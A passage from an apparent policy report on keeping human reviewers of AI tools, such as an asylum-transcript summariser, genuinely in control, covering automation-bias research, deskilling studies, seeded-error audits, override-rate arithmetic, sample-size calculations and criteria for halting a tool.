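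Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The comparison group received correct advice on all six cases, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect help from correct advice as well as harm from wrong advice.

The same team tried a different remedy in 2026, with 72 doctors trained in using AI and ChatGPT-5.1. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half the doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each suggestion, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues help doctors at the moment of decision but don't train them, and they add another AI opinion about where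 to look. A green light beside an incomplete summary would give a caseworker another reason not to open the transcript.

Teaching people to write better prompts also has limits. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After participants were trained in writing prompts, the AI repeated their wrong rankings less often, but errors still spread through the conversation. A reviewer who tells a chatbot which way she is leaning may likewise get her own view back and mistake it for confirmation.

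Training may also make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils who had attended a short workshop accepted fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions. But they were only slightly better overall than other pupils at telling vague prompts from well-specified ones, and that difference could be due to chance. A caseworker who became more suspicious in this way would reject more of the AI's good advice along with the bad.

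In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The newer experiments fit that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, but they also suggest that a well-worded warning can reduce the bias. That is worthwhile, since the warning adds only a sentence to the screen.

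### Meeting failures in training

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully after experiencing its failures than after only being warned about them. The 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the aid occasionally gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others were told only that it could fail. The researchers recorded how much information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis.

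Participants who had encountered failures checked more, but their checking was still often incomplete, and the experience did not guarantee that they would later reject a false diagnosis.

A companion experiment suggests that such practice helps people mainly with the kind of failure they have already experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, exposed some of another 24 participants to faults that the system's alarm failed to report. These participants later relied less on the alarm and missed fewer faults, but were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Both experiments were small. If the pattern holds for case files, a reviewer who has practised only on false dates and names won't be much better at noticing omissions.

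People also need to find out when they were wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tried to tell AI-written texts from human ones. Those who saw the right answer after each attempt chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a mistaken rule about what AI writing looks like.

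Feedback also helps people decide how far to trust a model. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answers and adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. A caseworker seldom gets such feedback, especially about facts that a summary left out.

### Whether people lose the skill

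Practice with a tool doesn't necessarily preserve the ability to work without it, and some kinds of help may weaken that ability. Spatola's *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. His later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), reports that people relied increasingly on assistance that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. An index that points a caseworker to the relevant pages is closer to instructions, while a recommendation to refuse is an answer.

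The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results for 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

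Chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large, but the AI may not have caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients or the season could have differed between the two periods, or the drop could have been part of a longer trend. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

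A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, carried out before the doctors had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

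| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their later detection rate was 36.3%, but the increase disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did few of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The inexperienced doctors therefore didn't lose skill, but there is no clear evidence that they learned from the AI.

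The Polish doctors used AI with some patients and not others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. A caseworker who uses a summariser on most days is in the Polish doctors' position, so the Norwegian result is only partly reassuring for her.

The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

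A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline after an AI came into use, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But the study ran for three years, and doctors may improve with experience in that time whatever tools they have. The three studies give an institution reason to check its reviewers' unaided work, but not to assume that their skills are declining. Reading a long file for what matters is also a very different skill from spotting a polyp, and might decline faster or more slowly.

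### Artificial threats at airports

An airport security screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. To keep screeners alert, airports have long used threat image projection software, which inserts X-ray images of weapons or bombs into scans of real passengers' bags during ordinary shifts. Screeners are not told which scans have been altered.

If she reports the threat, she immediately sees a message that it was artificial, and she inspects the real image before the bag moves on. If she clears the bag, she sees a message that she missed an artificial threat. The airport records her results and can give her more training on the objects she tends to overlook. EU aviation rules let this practice count towards a screener's regular training if the library holds at least 6,000 images and she spends enough of her working time on the equipment.

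Laboratory research helps explain why artificial threats could work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In a 2007 paper, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards, when they had no feedback.

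It is harder to show that threat images help screeners catch more real weapons, because real ones are rare. Screeners could also learn to recognise images that look artificial, which would raise their scores without making passengers safer.

Practice in judging independently may matter more as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that it costs more to keep people vigilant when an AI seldom fails. A caseworker who finds an error in every tenth summary is often reminded to check, but she may stop checking if she finds only one in every 500.

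### A practice routine for case reviewers

An institution can't copy the airport method exactly. A screener can look at the bag again within seconds, but a false statement planted in a live asylum summary might end up in a real decision. So practice cases should come from closed files, with identifying details changed, and the software should keep them out of the system that issues decisions.

A specialist would read the whole record and prepare a summary with one known fault, such as the missing police visit, a false date or wording that plays down the threats. Other practice cases would have a wrong recommendation, and some would have no fault at all, so that reviewers don't learn to distrust everything. The case would appear in the reviewer's queue like any other. After she recorded her findings, but before she started drafting a letter, the software would show that the case was an exercise.

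The reviewer would then see what she had missed and on which page. Feedback should cover the facts, not the verdict, since two good caseworkers can disagree about whether a claimant is credible. They should still agree that the transcript records a visit to the police and that the visit is relevant to the claim.

Practice cases train her to catch the tool's failures. She should also decide some live cases, perhaps one in ten, chosen at random, from the source record alone, to keep up the skill of working without the tool. The agency would give her no AI summary, score or ranking for these cases, even after she had reached a view, whereas in human-first review she eventually sees the AI's output. A colleague could read a few of the same files and discuss them with her soon afterwards. She should also receive the tribunal's reasons whenever a judge overturns one of her decisions, though these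 may arrive many months later.

The Home Office pilot gives a rough idea of how much time this training would take. Its tool saved 23 minutes per transcript, so doing every tenth case without it would lose an average of 2.3 minutes per case. One practice case for every 20 live ones, at an hour each including feedback, would add 3 minutes per live case. Together they would use a little under a quarter of the time saved, not counting the work of preparing the practice cases.

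This proposal draws on airports and laboratory experiments, so an agency should try it with some reviewers first and compare them with the rest. Auditors can also use planted errors to measure performance, but if every practice case might count against reviewers, they will learn less and may start warning one another which cases are fake.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

EU law requires much less than this. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who use AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, changed this to measures "to support the development of AI literacy". It also states that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Lewis Silkin's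 *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026.

The duty remains binding. EU governments had wanted to make it voluntary and the Parliament something more prescriptive, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm describes the compromise as an obligation of means, which requires employers to make an effort but not to achieve a result. The legislators explained that a stringent duty didn't suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on small firms in particular.

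An employer must still take into account what its staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it affects. A general course on writing prompts would therefore be a poor fit for officials who decide asylum claims. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply.

Article 4 covers more than high-risk systems, so it can apply to uses outside the Act's list, such as the "la Caixa" Foundation's grant filter. But according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. An employer could probably comply by teaching reviewers how the tool fails, without giving them practice at catching failures or any cases to judge without AI. Article 26's stricter requirement for trained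 overseers applies only to high-risk systems and has been postponed.

### What training cannot supply

A trained reviewer still needs time to use what she has learned, and productivity targets like the Home Office's may not leave her enough. A caseworker who has learned to look for omissions but has 20 minutes for a 50-page transcript will have to skip some pages. Her manager should reduce her caseload before booking her on another course.

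She also needs access to the source record. Training may make her suspect that a summary is incomplete, but she can't find the missing police visit if the transcript is in a system she isn't allowed to open. According to research on meaningful oversight cited in *From model failure to system harm*, an article on the safety of AI in healthcare, a clinician's presence is not enough without the mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene.

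Reviewers have to be able to use their authority in everyday work. A caseworker may have the formal power to reject a recommendation but hesitate to use it if each disagreement means extra paperwork and a conversation with her manager. She may also hesitate if careful checking hurts her figures, so an extra hour spent finding the police visit in the transcript should not count against her monthly target.

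## Testing whether reviewers still judge for themselves

An institution can give its reviewers training, time and the source record and still not know whether they judge cases themselves. Its files usually contain a name, a timestamp and a count of how often reviewers departed from the AI's recommendation. The name and timestamp show only that someone clicked. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, recruitment software puts low-scoring candidates in a red band and a hiring manager confirms their rejection. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and counts the decisions as solely automated.

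### What an override rate can hide

The override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the AI, looks more informative. It depends on three things:

override rate = *e*·*c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly reject. Suppose two reviewers each decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is wrong in 10% of them.

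| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught (*c*) | 50% | 5% |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected (*f*) | 0% | 5% |
| Overrides | 50 + 0 = 50 | 5 + 45 = 50 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 50 | 95 + 45 = 140 |

The AI alone would have made 100 wrong decisions. Reviewer A halves that number. Reviewer B is as likely to reject a correct output as an incorrect one, so her rejections are no better than random, and she ends up with 140 wrong decisions. A manager who looked only at the override rate could not tell the two reviewers apart.

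The override rate does limit how high *c* can be: each caught error requires an override, so *c* is at most the override rate divided by *e*. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override it in 2%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on oversight in software security, takes the extreme case and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are judging well either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, since *f* may account for most of it.

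To use the ceiling, an institution has to estimate the AI's error rate, *e*, by having people check a random sample of the AI's outputs against the source record. Any errors the reviewers missed are among the cases where they agreed with the AI, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements as well as overrides. If the AI only writes a summary, reviewers have no recommendation to override, so there is no override rate to measure.

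### Seeded errors

A more direct way to find *c* is to plant known errors in the AI's output for test cases and count how many of those errors reviewers catch. Test cases without a planted error give an estimate of *f*. Specialists can prepare both kinds of test case the same way as practice cases, but an audit works only if reviewers don't recognise them as tests.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how much it matters whether reviewers recognise a test. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with known cancers, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported noticing the added cases. Months later, six of them read all 100 images in an announced session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary work.

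Evans and colleagues attribute the gap to the rarity of cancer in the clinic, where it appeared in only about 1% of images, compared with half in the announced session. The radiologists in the announced session also knew they were in a study, which could explain the gap instead. Either way, reviewers will probably do better on a test in a training room than they do at their desks.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory in Texas, routinely gives its analysts tests disguised as real casework. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that its quality staff submitted 973 fake cases between 2015 and 2018, with invented suspects and realistic packaging. By 2018 the target was for fake cases to make up 5% of each section's casework. Analysts spotted 51 of the 901 completed fakes, some because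 the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never handled it. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who identifies a fake and charges a dollar for a wrong guess.

All 901 completed cases were satisfactory by the laboratory's standards, which is impressive, but those standards were sometimes generous. In one case, an analyst had extracted only part of some text messages from a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases, and those changes were arguably more useful than the perfect score.

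The testers themselves caused some of the unexpected results. In one case, the quality staff contaminated a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and an analyst found methamphetamine in it. An institution therefore has to check its seeded cases before it blames a reviewer for missing something.

### Planting an omission

Omissions are the errors an institution most needs to test for, and they are hard to plant. Someone editing an asylum summary could delete the police's refusal to take a statement but overlook a later sentence about the claimant hiding "because the police would not help". Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they removed facts from doctors' notes for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed verification, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no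 longer read naturally.

The seeded error also has to matter to the decision. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents a method of comparing radiology reports, inserted errors intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know this graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. A reviewer who lets an insignificant error through may have noticed it and sensibly ignored it. Specialists outside the test team should therefore grade each seeded error beforehand, and the audit should use only those they think could change a decision.

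A test can't realistically require reviewers to find every important fact that an AI summary omits. Bedi and colleagues, in *CARE* (2026), asked three clinicians to read AI summaries beside the source documents and mark what was missing. Without software help, they found 50.4% of the omissions, a figure that Fox and colleagues report and consider optimistic. These clinicians had the source in front of them and knew that their job was to find omissions. A caseworker with a target to meet will probably find fewer, so it is more useful to compare how many important facts reviewers miss with and without a summary.

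Using a second AI to do the marking would not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of having a model judge a note against the transcript. The judges scored a faulty note below a clean copy in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when content had been omitted, where chance would give 50%. Making the model list the facts in the transcript and check each one helped, but even the better version of this method found only 37% of the notes with omissions.

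An institution can also track what happens to the real mistakes its AI makes. In an audit of 50 AI drafts, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced doctor left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but when the same doctors wrote notes for those patients without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. Real errors are more convincing than planted ones, but at seven in 50 drafts, they accumulate slowly.

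Seeds can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In laboratory simulations of breast screening, Chen and Howe (2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*) found that inserted test images made people readier to report a tumour, but found no convincing evidence that people became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. Caseworkers who expect traps might likewise reject more summaries, good and bad. This would appear as a rise in *f* on the clean test cases.

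The formula can also be used to check the test results against live reviews. Suppose the test cases give *c* = 60% and *f* = 2%, and the AI's error rate is 10%. Reviewers should then override about 7.8% of live cases (6% + 1.8%). If they override only 3%, they may be recognising the test cases, the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, or the AI may be more accurate than the institution thought.

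Most institutions will also have too few seeds to judge individuals. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 seeds could have a true catch rate between about 27% and 73%. Giving twenty reviewers five seeds each would measure the team's rate to within roughly ten percentage points.

### Cases decided without the AI

An institution can test whether the AI changes decisions in ordinary cases where nothing is obviously wrong by withholding the AI's output from a random share of live cases. This could be the same tenth that reviewers decide unaided to keep up their skill. Seeded errors can't measure the AI's effect on ordinary cases because they only test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

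Software decides on arrival which cases will be reviewed without the AI's output, so neither managers nor reviewers can move a difficult one to the other group. The AI still processes these cases, but its output goes into a locked file. The institution then compares the two groups' approval rates, quality grades and results on appeal. If the AI makes recommendations, the institution can also compare how often reviewers agreed with them. If reviewers match the AI in 95% of cases when they see its recommendation and in 80% when they don't, the 15-point difference is the AI's influence on them.

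The comparison can't show whether that influence is good. Reviewers might be copying the AI's errors or accepting its corrections, and the institution would have to examine the cases to find out. Equal approval rates can also hide changes in individual decisions. If the AI causes 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong grants, the approval rate stays the same even though 100 people receive the wrong decision.

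Reviewers who have grown used to summaries may have become slower or less thorough without them. The unaided group would then do worse than reviewers who never had the tool, and the comparison would make the tool look better than it is. An institution can guard against this by running the test from the first day it uses the tool, before reviewers get used to the summaries.

### How many cases a comparison needs

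A random comparison is only useful if it is large enough. Suppose reviewers approve 40% of claims without the AI, and the institution wants to know whether the AI lowers this to 35%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases needed in each group is about

7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

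The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The difference is squared, so small changes need very large samples.

| Fall in approvals | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% to 30% | about 350 |
| 40% to 35% | about 1,470 |
| 40% to 38% | about 9,300 |

Withholding the AI from a tenth of cases, rather than half, requires fewer unaided cases but more cases in total. To detect a fall from 40% to 35%, the institution would need about 830 cases without the AI and 7,500 with it. A national asylum authority might decide that many in a few months, but a small grant programme might never reach that number.

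In the UK asylum pilot, staff logged 334 cases with the summariser and 95 without. If about 40% of claims succeed, the smallest difference that these numbers would reliably detect is

2.8 × √(0.24 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points. Had the summaries cut approvals from 40% to 30%, turning a quarter of successful claims into refusals, the pilot would more likely than not have missed it. Even this is optimistic, because only 15 decision-makers worked without the tool in each phase, and one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The Home Office doesn't describe assigning staff or cases at random, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

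The department judged quality on a sample of those decisions but did not publish the sample's size. If assessors had checked 50 decisions from each group and passed 75% of both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from 17 percentage points worse to 17 points better. The evaluation's summary states that the tools "did not appear to impact" decision quality, but its conclusion states that the summariser "did not impact on decision quality". The data support only the first, more cautious wording, and only for summaries that specialists had already checked.

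The evaluation also reports that no assessor linked a failed decision to the tool. But a decision-maker could miss a fact because the summary omitted it or because they overlooked it in the transcript, and the letter would be the same either way. An assessor would have to compare the letter, the summary and the transcript to tell which had happened.

Before claiming that a tool does no harm, an institution should decide how much harm would matter, as the researchers did in the MASAI breast-screening trial. It would need about 1,500 cases in each group to rule out a fall of five percentage points from a 40% approval rate. The Home Office recommended larger evaluations and continuous monitoring after the pilot.

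### Deciding again from the source record

Blind re-decision needs fewer cases because it compares two judgments of the same case. The institution draws a random sample of finished decisions and gives a second reviewer the source record for each, without the AI's output or the first reviewer's conclusion. When the two reviewers disagree, a senior colleague looks for the reason. If the first reviewer overlooked the police visit and the summary had omitted it, the AI probably shaped the decision.

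The Houston laboratory does something similar with firearms evidence. Normally, the second examiner who verifies a conclusion can see the first examiner's notes. The laboratory hid those notes in 40 blind verifications, and in eight cases the two examiners reached different conclusions about at least one item. They settled all eight by discussion. Hundl and colleagues give no comparable figure for ordinary verification, but a second examiner who can see the first one's conclusion has less reason to work out her own.

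Competent people disagree even without an AI, sometimes widely, so disagreement between reviewers does not prove that the first one followed the AI. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 decisions that an automated judge had marked as errors. Their agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable.

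An institution therefore needs to know how often two unaided reviewers disagree. Suppose they disagree in 15 of 100 cases, while a reviewer with the AI and a blind second reviewer disagree in 18. At most, the three extra disagreements would suggest that the AI had an effect, and with only 100 cases they could easily be due to chance. The institution can measure the unaided rate by having second reviewers also decide some of the cases where the AI's output was withheld from the first reviewer.

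A low disagreement rate can also be misleading. If both reviewers have worked with the same summariser for years, they may have learned to look for the same things. Some second reviewers should come from outside the unit, or be tribunal lawyers who have never used the tool.

### Defending a decision without the summary

Re-decision tests the outcome, but ownership also means being able to explain a judgment and answer a challenge. An institution can test this by having a colleague question the reviewer within a day or two of a decision. The colleague has read the source record but not the AI's output. The reviewer may consult the transcript but not the summary or her decision letter. The colleague asks what persuaded her, what counted against her conclusion and what would have changed her mind, then raises an objection based on the transcript.

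Afterwards, someone compares the reviewer's answers with the summary. If she cites only facts from the summary and the objection about the police surprises her, she probably based her decision on it. If she explains why the police's refusal made no difference, she owns that judgment even if her colleague disagrees.

People can, however, give fluent reasons for decisions they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. A caseworker could invent reasons just as sincerely, so the questions should be about particular pages. The test also favours reviewers who are articulate or have good memories. It takes perhaps an hour of two people's time, so it suits a few decisions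 a month, chosen at random and including some in which the reviewer agreed with the AI.

### Reading time and opened documents

Case-management software logs details of every decision at almost no cost, such as how long a transcript stayed open and how much of a draft the reviewer changed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used such logs to follow 75 health workers in New York whose system drafted replies to patients. The workers used 19.4% of the drafts, so they didn't accept them automatically, but this figure doesn't show how carefully they read the ones they used.

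These signals are useful mainly when they are extreme. The Cigna doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denial, which is too short to read any of the file, but a reviewer who has a transcript open for an hour may have spent part of it on a phone call or at lunch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time allowed for the decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs. This comparison tests the workload as much as the reviewer, and a manager can make it for a whole team.

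Once reviewers learn that managers count their minutes, they can leave documents open and scroll to the end. Careful staff who read quickly would look worse than colleagues who do this. Continuous monitoring of individuals could also make them less willing to admit that they skipped pages, which the system owner needs to know. It is better to keep the logs out of performance reviews and use them to choose which teams or case types to test more closely.

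### Test cases, real people and who runs the audit

The ICO's guidance for auditors, *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. It doesn't specify whether the cases should be real. Using a live claim would make the test realistic but could lead to a wrongful refusal, a risk the claimant has not agreed to.

The hospital and the crime laboratory both avoided this. Evans and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and written consent from the radiologists, gave the old images fictitious names and kept the results out of official reports. The Houston staff registered their own fingerprints under aliases in a local database only, so that the tests wouldn't reach state or federal records. Using closed files, which are already the best source of practice cases, would protect asylum claimants in the same way. Reviewers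 would still have less time for real claimants if one case in 20 were a test.

Reviewers should know that the institution tests them and what happens to their results, but not when the tests occur. An individual's score on a handful of planted test cases is too uncertain to justify discipline, but a team that misses most planted omissions needs a smaller caseload, a different tool or both.

The people who run the tests should not depend on the tool's success. Houston's quality division is separate from the sections it tests and reports directly to the laboratory's executives. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a testing programme of this kind needs at least two full-time staff. In a government department, the unit that promised ministers a time saving should not write or mark the planted test cases. Nor should the supplier, who knows which errors its model seldom makes. *Beyond accuracy*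 (2026), on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It notes that one public body may both provide and deploy a system. In that case, an outside inspector should at least be able to repeat the tests.

### Results that should stop the tool

An institution should write down what result would make it stop before it sees any results, because afterwards it will have contracts, savings and reputations to protect. The limits depend on the harm a wrong decision does. For an asylum summariser, a reasonable set might be:

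- If specialists find that summaries repeatedly omit one kind of decisive fact, such as sexual violence, the system owner suspends the tool for those claims the same day, without waiting for a significant result.
- If reviewers with summaries miss more decisive facts than reviewers without them, by more than a margin fixed in advance, the department withdraws the summaries until a new version passes the same test.
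- If the department hasn't collected enough cases by an agreed date to rule out serious harm, permission to use the tool lapses.

The last rule matters because a small test seldom finds anything, and an institution could otherwise use a tool for years because of a result like the pilot's. Frequent checking, however, makes false alarms more likely. Someone who looks at the accumulating data ten times and stops at the first significant difference has nearly a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Statisticians can correct for this, but a department might accept some false alarms if the alternative is continuing to harm people.

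A named person must be able to act on the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that assesses job applicants. A front-line overseer can ignore the software's assessment of one applicant and judge her independently, while those who monitor the whole system or its legal compliance can switch it off. This division makes sense because a reviewer who sees one odd case seldom knows whether it is part of a pattern.

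Stopping also has to be practical. The ICO advises organisations to have a fallback and to return to manual review if automated decisions fall below the agreed standard. Based on the pilot's figures, reviewing each transcript would take nearly 50% longer without the asylum summariser. If the Home Office had already cut staff to match the time saved, it could not stop using the summariser without creating a backlog, whatever the test results. It would also have to decide which past cases to reopen, starting with refusals where the summary had left out the kind of fact identified in the tests.

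Sometimes reviewers will fail the tests even though the AI's decisions are accurate. For example, they may miss most seeded errors in a task where real errors are very rare. The institution might then reasonably keep the tool, but it should stop telling applicants that a person made the decision, and give them the notice and the right to human review that the law requires for automated decisions.
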